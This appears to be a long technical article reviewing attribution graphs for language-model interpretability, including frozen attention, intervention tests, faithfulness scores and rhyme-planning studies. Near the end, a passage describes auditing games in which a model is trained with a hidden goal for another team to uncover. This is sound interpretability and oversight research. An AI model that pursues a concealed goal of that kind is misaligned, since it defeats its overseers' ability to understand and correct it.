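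They think they needed that many heads because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. An ordinary attribution graph can't predict this compensation because it holds attention fixed whatever else changes.

A pair of questions about a banana's color best shows what frozen attention hides. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features behind the answer get strong input from fairly generic features on the word "banana". These inputs differ slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that would explain the opposite answers.

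The two cases differed in which attention heads carried the information. What the researchers call concordance heads carried it in the yellow case, and discordance heads carried it in the red case. "Yellow" and "banana" features together raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one at the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model seemed to use the same heads to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence, in either the banana or the arithmetic example, that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the question.

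The extension also requires knowing which heads carried each edge. This is hard when two transcoder features are several layers apart, because the information may have passed through a chain of heads. If there are five attention layers between them with 20 heads each, and the information can skip any layer or pass through one head in it, there are 21⁵, or about four million, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But edges that pass through an MLP are then no longer linear, and they acknowledge that the attributions may be harder to interpret, or may hold only very close to the original prompt.

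Errors also remain a problem. In the multiple-choice example, researchers found that attention heads attend to the right option because of "correct answer" features on it, but they couldn't fully trace how the model computes those features because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

### Graphs with attention features

The OpenMOSS team's "complete replacement models" replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. They combine transcoders with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which breaks an attention layer into many small units, only a few of which are active at a time. The team introduced these models in February 2026, according to the page for *Llamascopium*, its library for training sparse dictionaries.

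In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give "attention superposition" as the reason for using such units. This is the idea that a model may spread one attention behaviour over several heads, or pack several behaviours into one head. They report that Lorsa units include cleaner and more specific versions of known head types, such as induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and successor heads, which go from one item in a sequence to the next.

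Since April 2026, Neuronpedia users have been able to generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Lin and colleagues show a new version of the Dallas graph in which triangles stand for attention units and circles for transcoder features. Each triangle has a dashboard that shows the attention pattern behind its top activations. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that selecting a triangle also brings up the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention, along with totals for single features, like those at the edges of the table above. Readers can therefore investigate why a unit attended to "Dallas", which they could not do with the older graphs.

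Neither announcement gives replacement or completeness scores for the new graphs, so it's hard to say how much of the missing computation they recover. Early results were modest. In the 2025 preprint of the Lorsa paper, the team sparsified a whole two-layer model and got a clear graph of induction, but the model was too weak to show much else. The new graphs also add a second set of dictionaries, with its own reconstruction errors and labels to check.

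*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead of the graph. Extra training makes the model's attention sparse, so that most connections between tokens have no effect. Across ten pruned graphs, ordinary GPT-2 needed on average 16.1 times as many query–key pairs and 3.4 times as many heads as the sparse model to account for 90 per cent of the attribution. In one case, five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80 per cent of it, compared with more than forty in GPT-2. The smaller graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may not solve the task the way the original did.

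Other researchers study attention without a replacement model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces a method that identifies the signals behind each head's attention from a single run of the original model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores into contributions from interpretable components and reports how much of each score remains unexplained.

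The label for an attention head may also fit only one prompt. Kamath and colleagues name heads for their role in the example at hand and don't expect them to play only that role elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a viewer that some of the same team later built for exploring attention heads, much as people explore features with feature dashboards.

However, freezing attention is still common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which appeared in the same month as Neuronpedia's new graphs, freezes it. Anyone reading a graph should check for attention nodes before concluding that a word didn't matter.

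### Answers the model suppressed

If Haiku gave "B" a probability of 97 per cent, a graph made with circuit-tracer's defaults would trace back only from "B". It would explain why the probability of "B" was high much better than why the probability of "C" was low.

Tracing back from "C" as well would help only partly. Suppose the model has a "say C" feature, which gets +3 from option C being present and −4 from a feature that detects that 1865 is the wrong year. The total is −1, so the feature stays inactive, and the graph has no node for it and no edges for the +3 or the −4. Yet the −4 may be why the model didn't answer C, since without it the feature would have had an activation of 3.

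Graphs show inhibition only when it is too weak to turn a feature off completely. If the second input had been −2 instead of −4, the feature would have stayed active at 1, and the graph would have had a negative edge into the feature.

Researchers can look for such cases by comparing prompts. If the question asked when the American Civil War ended, "say C" would presumably be active, and an analyst who saw it in that graph could notice that it is missing from the original one. Researchers could also suppress the feature that recognises wrong years and check whether "say C" turns on.

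Changing the graph's target, for example to the logit for "B" minus the logit for "C", helps show inhibition by active features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) replaces the output token as the target with a linear probe's score for a concept. The graph then shows which features made that concept detectable inside the model, so an analyst could trace a concept that the model represented but didn't express in its output. Features with zero activation would still be missing.

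Attention has a similar problem, because the weight on one position depends on the scores of the others. Suppose a head gives positions A, B and C scores of 3 each, which softmax turns into equal weights of 0.33. If something lowers the scores for A and C to 0, the weight on B rises to 0.91, although B's score hasn't changed. Splitting B's score into pairs of features would then reveal nothing about why the head attends mostly to B. Kamath and colleagues have the scores for every position, including the negative contributions, but they still have to search by hand for the important inhibitory ones.

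### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph for 57 + 39 shows how the model got 96, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds two numbers in general. In their joint report on circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" for this reason. They make the same point about the Dallas graph, which shows the steps to "Austin" but not how models store facts in general.

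A log from one run of a tax program has the same limitation. If the taxpayer has no children, the log won't include the rules for child benefits or show that such rules exist. Likewise, the graph for 57 + 39 can't show what the model does for 57 + 31, where there is nothing to carry.

One way around this is to study the virtual weights that don't depend on the prompt. Interference makes them harder to interpret than a graph, but Ameisen and colleagues used them to study the addition of small numbers.

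Another approach is to make many graphs and look for what they share. The joint report describes merging graphs automatically as future work, and suggests it for the "greater-than" task in GPT-2, where some features are active only for a narrow range of years. Arora and colleagues' clustering does part of this by averaging over prompts. Michael Kenney's circuit-motifs tool, which Lin and colleagues featured in April 2026, uses a method from systems biology to analyse the wiring patterns in any graph in Neuronpedia's format. These patterns are easier to compare across prompts than individual features are, but two circuits with the same wiring can do different things.

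*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) analyses many graphs automatically, so people don't have to read each one. Its software makes a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, measures the graph's structure, and gives the measurements to a classifier that predicts whether the step is correct. The hypothesis is that faulty reasoning produces graphs with a recognisable structure. An accurate classifier could be useful even if nobody knew what mechanism produced that structure.

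Making one graph per step also limits each graph to part of the reasoning. With about a hundred active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 1,000 feature nodes and up to half a million pairs that an edge could connect. A 1,000-token prompt has 100,000 nodes and up to five billion pairs. Pruning shrinks the graph that people see, but a long prompt gives the analyst many more candidates to choose from.

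### Lost geometry

Comparing many graphs may still give the wrong picture of an algorithm if the features hide the structure it uses. The joint report discusses a case of this in arithmetic. Kantamneni and others found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover a helix. They contain what Lindsey and colleagues call "lookup table features", each of which responds to a particular combination of inputs, such as one number ending in 7 and the other in 9.

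The likely cause is the training objective. Ameisen and colleagues train their cross-layer transcoder to minimise the sum of two terms:

reconstruction error = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖²

sparsity penalty = λ Σ tanh(c × decoder length × activation)

Here ŷ is the reconstruction, y is the real MLP output, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. Neither term rewards the dictionary for giving similar inputs similar features.

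The effect is simpler to show with a circle, which is what a helix looks like from one end. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, 7 is at 252 degrees, with coordinates (−0.31, −0.95). Because activations can't be negative, one dictionary could use four features, for right, left, up and down. The digit 7 would activate "left" at 0.31 and "down" at 0.95. Another dictionary could have one feature for each of the ten digits, and 7 would activate only its own.

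Both dictionaries rebuild every digit exactly. The first uses two active features for eight of the ten digits, while the second always uses one, so the second gets a lower sparsity penalty. The second has more features in total, but the objective doesn't penalize that.

On the circle, a single rule, adding the angles, works for every pair of digits. For 7 + 9, the angles sum to 252 + 324 = 576 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 216 degrees, the position of 6, which is the last digit of 16. With one feature per digit, the natural way to represent the same operation is a table with an entry for each pair of digits, or 55 entries if order doesn't matter. A graph for 57 + 39 would show one of these entries, and someone who collected graphs for all 55 pairs might reasonably conclude that the model had memorised a table.

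Someone could still reconstruct the circle from the second dictionary by comparing all ten decoder directions, since those for neighbouring digits have a cosine similarity of 0.81. An attribution graph doesn't display these similarities, so the nodes for "7" and "8" look no more alike than those for "7" and "2".

The lookup tables may still be real, since a model could use a helix for some parts of addition and memorised combinations for others. The joint report claims only that transcoders may match a model's behaviour prompt by prompt without reflecting the overall structure of its representations.

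Rhymes raise the same uncertainty. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", and dedicated features for the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces. They suggest training new kinds of replacement model that preserve the relationships between inputs.

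### What a gallery of graphs can show

The best-known collection of attribution graphs is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. They estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to pin down. They describe the published examples, which are successes, as a biased sample.

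The quarter is the share of graphs that the researchers themselves judged satisfying, not the share that were accurate. A graph can be correct as far as it goes and still be too tangled, or too full of error nodes, for anyone to learn much from it. Some of the satisfying graphs may also be wrong, since a simple story is more satisfying than a messy one.

The study's published cases are more trustworthy than that might suggest, because the researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions and tried to choose cases before running those experiments. They therefore mostly picked cases because the graphs looked interesting rather than because the tests had worked.

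The researchers describe their cases as existence proofs, a kind of claim that a single good example can support. If the Dallas case holds up, Haiku sometimes works out the state before it names the capital. The case doesn't show that Haiku usually answers two-step questions this way, or that it uses only this route for Dallas. The researchers also found a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Even for the successful cases, they write that they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

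Readers also can't use the gallery to judge how common a mechanism is. In one case study, Haiku seems to choose a rhyming word before it writes the line. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Because the feature dictionary may not capture every planned word, Haiku could be planning in anywhere from about half of those poems to all of them.

Selection can also distort the overall picture of the model, because graphs are more likely to fail when the important step is a choice about where to attend. Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of all prompts depend on such a step, and that graphs explain 5 per cent of those prompts and 45 per cent of the rest. The overall success rate would be a quarter, as in the Haiku study, but nine out of ten published graphs would come from the second group. Readers would see very little of how the model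 handles the first. Kamath and colleagues' examples suggest that the bias is in this direction.

The figure of a quarter also comes from one model, one dictionary of 30 million features, and the prompts that one team chose to try in early 2025. A Neuronpedia user can't infer from it how often a graph of Gemma-2-2B will make sense. According to the joint report, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on the site by August 2025, but the report doesn't estimate how many were informative.

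To learn how often a mechanism occurs, researchers have to choose the prompts before seeing the graphs and report all the results. Birardi and Paulo came close to this when they tried every possible swap between two US states. Their success rate of 31 per cent at a fixed strength is better evidence of how reliably the groups work than a single successful change from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

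## What tests turn a graph into evidence for a mechanism?

In their joint report, Lindsey and other developers of attribution graphs write that the graphs "offer circuit hypotheses", which researchers can then check and refine with interventions. The edge weights are exact only for the local replacement model, so researchers have to change features in the original model and observe the effects.

How much a successful test shows depends on how strongly the researcher changes the features, what they hold fixed, and what they compare the result with.

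### Changing a feature in the original model

The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a feature's activation to zero. The original model contains no transcoder features, so the software adjusts the output of the MLP instead:

new output = old output + (new activation − old activation) × decoder direction

Suppose an MLP outputs (2, 3, 4, 0.3), and a feature with decoder direction (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) has an activation of 5. Ablating the feature subtracts (0, 3, 4, 0) and leaves (2, 0, 0, 0.3). Negative steering multiplies the activation by a negative number. With a factor of −1, the activation becomes −5 and the MLP output becomes (2, −3, −4, 0.3). Ameisen and colleagues often use negative factors because setting features to zero is often not enough to change the model's answer.

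In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path leads from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another leads from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. Researchers tested the graph by suppressing each group of features separately. Each suppression had a large effect on the answer but a comparatively small effect on the other group. This supports the graph's depiction of the paths as parallel, because if one group had fed the other, suppressing the first should have weakened both.

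Another test used Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The graph has separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer was still about the right size, but it ended in 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, however, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would give. The tests support the claim that the two paths are separate, but not this explanation of how the model handles a missing digit.

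Results like these support the claim that the model uses the features to produce its answer. They support a claim about the mechanism only if the graph also predicts how changing the features affects the steps between them and the output.

### Constrained and iterative patching

Cross-layer transcoders complicate interventions because each feature contributes to several layers. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the output of layer 2, and this causes the MLP in layer 3 to add 2. The transcoder may represent this as one feature that contributes 1 to layer 2 and 2 to layer 3. If a researcher adds both contributions during an ordinary run, the layer 3 MLP still adds its own 2, so the total there is 4 instead of 2.

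Constrained patching avoids this double counting:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers, such as 1 to 5.
3. Work out what each MLP output in the range would be with the feature's new activation.
4. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these values.
5. Let the later MLPs respond normally, and compare their features and the final output with the first run.

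MLPs inside the layer range can't respond to the change, so the test misses any effect that passes through them. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the "Analytics" features act mainly through other feature groups in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range extended further and began to cover those groups.

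Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond. At each layer through the end of the range, the software computes new feature activations from the changed state and uses them to compute the next MLP output. This captures indirect effects, but each step adds reconstruction error. The responses inside the range also come from the transcoder instead of the original MLPs, so this part of the test can't show whether the two behave alike. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking particular edges.

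Even constrained patching confirms some edges almost automatically. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the output. If attention is fixed and the patching range ends at the layer where B takes its input, suppressing A must lower B's input by the amount the graph gives, because the test repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say that the effect on B comes "for free", and that the real test is whether C and the output change as expected. A figure that shows only a group's immediate neighbours getting weaker is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism.

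### Choices that make a test easier to pass

Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed during these interventions, as they do in the graph, so neither the graph nor the test can show whether suppressing a feature would make the model attend to a different word.

Researchers also have to choose a steering factor. Transcoder activations are never negative, so even a factor of −1 creates a state that the transcoder could not produce, and stronger factors take the model further from its normal behavior. In the acronym example, suppressing the group "say _A" had only a minor effect at −1 but a noticeable one at −5, perhaps partly because this group has only one feature, while "say D_" has six. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of factors somewhat ad hoc, and suspect that they need strong ones because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They may be right, but strong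 steering can also change an answer by disrupting something unrelated. Steering random features equally strongly would help distinguish between these explanations.

They also choose the range of layers after seeing which one has the largest effect on the output. Suppose an irrelevant group has a 5 per cent chance of producing a convincing effect in any one range. With 17 independent ranges, the chance that at least one looks convincing is 1 − 0.95^17, or 58 per cent. The results for neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a control should still be tested in the same number of ranges.

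Most of these tests are also coarse. The researchers usually change a whole group of features and check only whether later groups get stronger or weaker, even though a graph in principle predicts the size of each feature's effect on every other feature.

A correct graph can also fail a test because a previously inactive feature replaces a suppressed one, or because later attention heads compensate, as they did in the "Aunt Sally" example.

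### Does the copy respond like the original?

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. For 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph gave for each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.72.

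That result is fairly strong, but the comparison ignored whether activations rose or fell, so it doesn't show that the direction of the effects in the graphs was correct. The patching range also covered only the feature's own layer and the next two, so some of the agreement was probably automatic.

A harder test compared the local replacement model directly with the original. The researchers made the same change to both models and measured its effect at each later layer. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because the squared distance between two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared length.

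The mismatch then grew from layer to layer. The differences drifted apart gradually in direction but much more in size, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is responsible. The original model divides a larger residual stream by a larger number, which helps to limit changes, but the copy always divides by the number from the first run. If a copy hypothetically overstated a change by 30 per cent at each layer, the change would be about 14 times its correct size after ten layers. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities and a smaller error after one layer, but the error grew slightly faster in the largest sets.

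Effects close to the changed feature are the easiest to predict, but some of them are almost guaranteed. Effects further away are a more informative test of the graph, though the copy is less reliable there. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate only "at a very coarse level". They also took these measurements on their own 18-layer research model, so the results don't show how faithful a Neuronpedia graph of Gemma or Qwen is.

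### Comparing labelled groups with random ones

Birardi and Paulo let attention change when they swapped one US state's features for another's, which removed one of the shared assumptions. They point out that success is stronger evidence when attention can change, because the setup guarantees fewer of the effects.

Besides random features, they used a second control: the features with the most influence on the output, chosen so that their total influence matched that of the labelled groups. The margin in the table is the average gap between the logit for the intended capital and the highest logit for any other capital:

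| Features changed | Successful swaps out of 2,450 (%) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled groups | 72.8 | +6.15 |
| Random features | 0.7 | −1.23 |
| Most influential features | 4.2 | −1.92 |

The comparison with influential features matters because pruning selects nodes by their influence. Changing influential features was not enough to produce the intended answer, so the labels carry information that the influence ranking doesn't.

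Birardi and Paulo add the scaled decoder vectors directly to the residual stream at later layers, which seems to be the approach that can double-count a feature's effect. This might exaggerate the effects, but it wouldn't explain the gap, since the controls used the same signs and a similar search for the best strength.

Some failures probably had little to do with the labels. The model rarely switched to the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska, and Birardi and Paulo think this is because it gave these cities low probabilities to begin with. The successful swaps are good evidence that the model uses the labelled groups to choose a capital, but they don't test whether the groups affect one another in the order the graph shows.

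### Comparing a graph with an older circuit

Researchers can also check a graph against a circuit found by another method. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a year later than 41. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied this behaviour with path patching. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt with the start year 1701, which almost any two-digit year can follow, and copied activations from that run into the original one. They traced the behaviour to a small circuit by checking which replacements hurt the model's performance. Certain neurons in the circuit's later MLPs promote years after the start year and suppress earlier ones.

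Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines the same behaviour with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 features. The researchers made one graph, for a war that started in 1711, and picked the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs. They then measured which years each feature promoted on about 100 versions of the prompt, each with a different start year. The results for five of the features were:

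| Feature | Start years (17__) | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | no clear pattern | mostly above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | only 11 | around 11 |
| 402486 | below 27 | low numbers |
| 399423 | odd numbers | even numbers |

Several features promote later years and suppress earlier ones, which partly matches the older circuit. But feature 349410 looks more like an entry in a lookup table than part of a general comparison. Feature 402486 seems to push in the wrong direction, although it ranked 14th of 137 in influence. Goodfire selected the features from a single graph, so a graph for 1750 might have contained similar features for other years. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from training transcoders to be sparse.

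The study also found a mismatch between a dashboard and a feature's effect on the output. In its top passages, feature 425104 responds to the larger years in a list, including one in Roman numerals. But it can promote 62 after a start year of 90. Goodfire doesn't know why. One possible reason is that the measurement covers each feature on its own and leaves out its effects on other features.

The comparison is limited because the older circuit is itself an interpretation, Goodfire chose the displayed features by hand, and the study reports no interventions. The study supports claims about when these features fire and which outputs they directly promote. To show that GPT-2 uses these features to compare years, someone would need to suppress them on all 100 prompts and count how often the model still predicted a later year.

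### Does a model plan its rhymes?

Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that can be proved wrong. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen do this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* by setting two conditions for saying that a model plans a word:

- Forward planning: an internal representation of the word causes the model to produce it more than one token later.
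- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word.

Finding information about a later word is not enough to meet either condition. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably read future numbers from its activations, but the model doesn't need to plan them. Forward planning can also be fairly trivial. A model that has read only "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin", and that representation might later cause it to write "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

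Hanna and Ameisen first studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", the model must choose "an" before it writes the noun. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest reliably chose "an" where "an" was correct. Its graphs contained features for the planned word, which activated features that promote the correct article.

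Setting the planning features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five often corrected the error, while multiplying random features did not help. The same interventions had almost no effect when "a" was the right answer, perhaps because the models favour the more common article anyway.

The "accountant" feature could still have promoted "an" directly, without the intermediate step in the graph. To check, the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the planning features now worsened the answer as often as it improved it. This is good evidence that the planning features act through the article features, and it supports a claim about the mechanism, although only for a short sequence of steps.

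The results for rhyming couplets were more mixed. The models' graphs had features at the end of the first line for the sound the second line should rhyme with. The researchers multiplied these features by −3 and added features for a different rhyme at seven times their normal strength, using values they found by manual search. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, a reasonable rate given that the best model rhymed only about 60 per cent of the time without intervention. This meets the condition for forward planning.

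To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the new line and from the line the model had written without the intervention. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and asked it to finish both lines. If the model had planned the new line around the new rhyme, it should have completed that line with the rhyme more often, but the success rate was about the same for both.

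So Qwen-3 seems to carry the rhyme forward without writing most of the line to suit it. In the earlier Haiku study, the planned word "rabbit" also appeared to shape the line. Model size could explain the difference, since Hanna and Ameisen saw weak signs of backward planning in their larger models. A few of the graphs contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", and steering with these sometimes produced a whole phrase like "in the night". Someone who saw only the rhyme features in a graph might have taken them as evidence of both kinds of planning.

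Other studies test rhyme planning without attribution graphs. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in the model where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where that information affects the output. To find the second kind, the researchers replace the model's entire state at one position and layer with the state from a run with a different rhyme. If the output changes to that rhyme, the model uses information stored there. This test avoids errors from transcoders and feature labels, but it doesn't show which features hold the information or how the model uses it.

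*What's the plan?* (2026) compares steering results with SAE features. In Gemma 2 9B, steering at either the last word of the first line or the line break after it can change the rhyme. An SAE feature for words that rhyme with "night" tends to fire at both positions. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering at the line break doesn't work, and a similar SAE feature doesn't distinguish the "night" rhyme from others there. The agreement between two different methods is encouraging, though the comparison involves only one feature in each model.

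### Scoring a whole circuit

Some researchers test a whole circuit by removing everything else and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. They call this the circuit's faithfulness, and a common formula is

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where each term is a score for the model's behaviour, and "nothing" is the score when every component has been ablated. Suppose the score is the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", and the full model scores 4. If a researcher ablates components by setting them to zero, the circuit might score 3 and "nothing" 0, giving a faithfulness of 0.75. If the researcher sets them to their average values instead, the circuit might score 2.5 and "nothing" 1. The faithfulness is then 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, for the same circuit.

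*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examines three published circuits and finds that small, reasonable changes in the ablation method often lead to significantly different faithfulness scores. A single score therefore means little unless the researchers explain how they removed the rest of the model.

The scores can also fall far outside the expected range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one feature circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in Gemma. The low score suggests the circuit is missing many features. A circuit can score above 1 when it leaves out components that work against the answer, such as features for the singular noun "cabinet" in "The keys on the cabinet".

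A good faithfulness score supports the claim that a circuit's components are together enough to produce the behaviour. It doesn't show that their labels are right, or that the full model depends on them when other paths through it could produce the same behaviour.

### Could another circuit explain the same behaviour?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards for circuits lead to a unique explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. In every case they studied, more than one explanation met the standards. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

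A network can have two hidden units that each fire when inputs A and B are both on, and an output that is on if either unit fires. A circuit with only one of the units, whichever it is, reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. Ablating either unit alone doesn't change the output, so someone relying on this test would wrongly conclude that neither unit matters.

The same circuit, with the same activations, can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a unit's value is high when both of its inputs are high and low otherwise. If high means true and low means false, the unit computes "A and B". If high means false and low means true, it computes "A or B", because its output is false only when both inputs are false.

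A successful intervention can support one proposed circuit without ruling out others. It's hard to say how common this problem is in language models, because nobody can check every possible circuit. Larger models have more room for alternatives, but they also allow more kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues discuss a framework that judges explanations by several complementary criteria. To choose between two circuits, researchers need an experiment for which the circuits predict different results.

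### Tests with a known answer

When researchers build a network themselves, they can compare a graph directly with the mechanism they put in. Suppose layer 1 outputs 1 when two inputs are both on, and layer 2 doubles layer 1's output. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both outputs perfectly with a single feature that detects the two inputs and contributes 1 to layer 1 and 2 to layer 2. An accurate description of the two steps would need two active features, so the sparsity penalty favours the less accurate version with one.

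The resulting graph shows one step from the inputs to the output of layer 2, wrongly leaving out layer 1. Deleting layer 1's output before it reaches layer 2 reveals the mistake, because layer 2's output falls from 2 to 0 in the real network but stays at 2 in the replacement. Passing tests like this would give much stronger support to a graph's account of the mechanism, though only for networks built in the same way.

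Auditing games use a similar idea with language models. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another team tries to discover it. The companion paper to Ameisen and colleagues' study includes graphs of a model with a hidden goal, based on work by Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein. Using graphs to find such a goal would show that they are useful for investigating models. It would be weaker evidence that the graphs describe the mechanism correctly, because the people who trained the model know what goal they gave it but not how the network carries it out. Eftekharizadeh's experiment with planted hints had the same limitation.

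## How has a common viewer changed what researchers report and accept?

Neuronpedia can generate an attribution graph in seconds. Testing the graph against matched controls takes much longer, and the shared format doesn't require it. The common format may have made it easier for readers to inspect a claim, reproduce it and compare it with others. It may also have led researchers to favour the models the tools support, short prompts, and claims that can be shown on one page. Both effects are hard to test because nobody knows what the same researchers would have done without the viewer, but recent papers give some indication.

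### Six papers side by side

The table below compares six papers from 2025 and 2026. They are an illustrative sample, not a survey, so the counts say nothing about how common a practice is. Three have come up already: the circuit-tracer paper by Hanna and colleagues, the probe-prompt study by Birardi and Paulo, and the training library by Draye and colleagues. The other three are new:

- Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, look for the smallest set of features that keeps a model's answer the same when the prompt changes.
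- Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trace circuits in a model that takes images as well as text.
- Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trace circuits in image generators, which start from random noise and remove it in steps.

The first four papers in the table use circuit-tracer or Neuronpedia. The last two adapt the method with their own code.

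| Paper | Model | Prompts | Scores | Interventions and comparisons | Shared with readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 3 | None for the worked cases | Two interventions, no control features | Code, two annotated graphs |
| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma-2-2B | 2,762 swaps | Replacement 0.53, completeness 0.83 (one graph) | Swaps, compared with random and high-influence features | Groups that Neuronpedia can display |
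| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B | One example graph | Replacement about 0.8, completeness about 0.95 | Available in the software | Code, a video |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 4,011 | Share of outputs preserved, stability, number of features | Features held fixed, compared with circuit-tracer's top 3, 5 and 10 | Printed inputs and outputs |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-it | Case studies | Variance the transcoders leave unexplained | Steering and patching, judged by eye | Code, models |
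| Mazur and colleagues | FLUX.1 and SD3.5 | About 150 graphs | Share of the target left unexplained | Ten blind-labelled experiments, some with matched controls | Code |

The graphs all have the same kinds of node and arrow, but the entries in the scores column have little in common. Using the same display has not led researchers to agree on a standard for reporting how good a graph is.

### What others could repeat

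The Dallas question is the best case for a common format. Lindsey and colleagues first described the route through "Texas" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are private, so outsiders could only read about it. Hanna and colleagues then found a similar route in Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo tested swaps between all 50 states, and Arora and colleagues studied the question in Llama 3.1 8B. The claim now has support from several groups and models.

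Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) repeated the analysis on many more prompts in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had a language model sort the descriptions of each graph's features into groups. For 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, the groups included one for the intermediate step. This is stronger evidence than any single graph that the pattern is common, but the labelling model may have inflated the count. If it learned in training that Dallas is in Texas, it could label vague descriptions "Texas". Giving it descriptions from unrelated graphs and counting how often it still found a state would show how much of the 97 to discount.

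Links have also made errors easier to find. The transcoders in Hanna and colleagues' text don't match those in their linked graph. This mismatch was discovered because the URL lists every pinned node, whereas a picture of the same circuit would have hidden it.

The third benefit is comparison. Yu and colleagues could test a new method against circuit-tracer because anyone can run circuit-tracer on the same sentences. Their own method goes through features in order of their contribution to the output. It keeps a feature only if holding it fixed makes the model's answer survive more changes to the prompt, and it stops when the answer survives 90 per cent of them. It then drops any feature it can do without. The table gives the percentage of altered prompts on which the answer stayed the same:

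| Features held fixed | Film reviews (SST-2) | Factual sentences (CounterFact) |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-tracer's top 3 | 46 | 48 |
| Circuit-tracer's top 5 | 41 | 49 |
| Circuit-tracer's top 10 | 31 | 50 |
| WASD | 92 | 93 |

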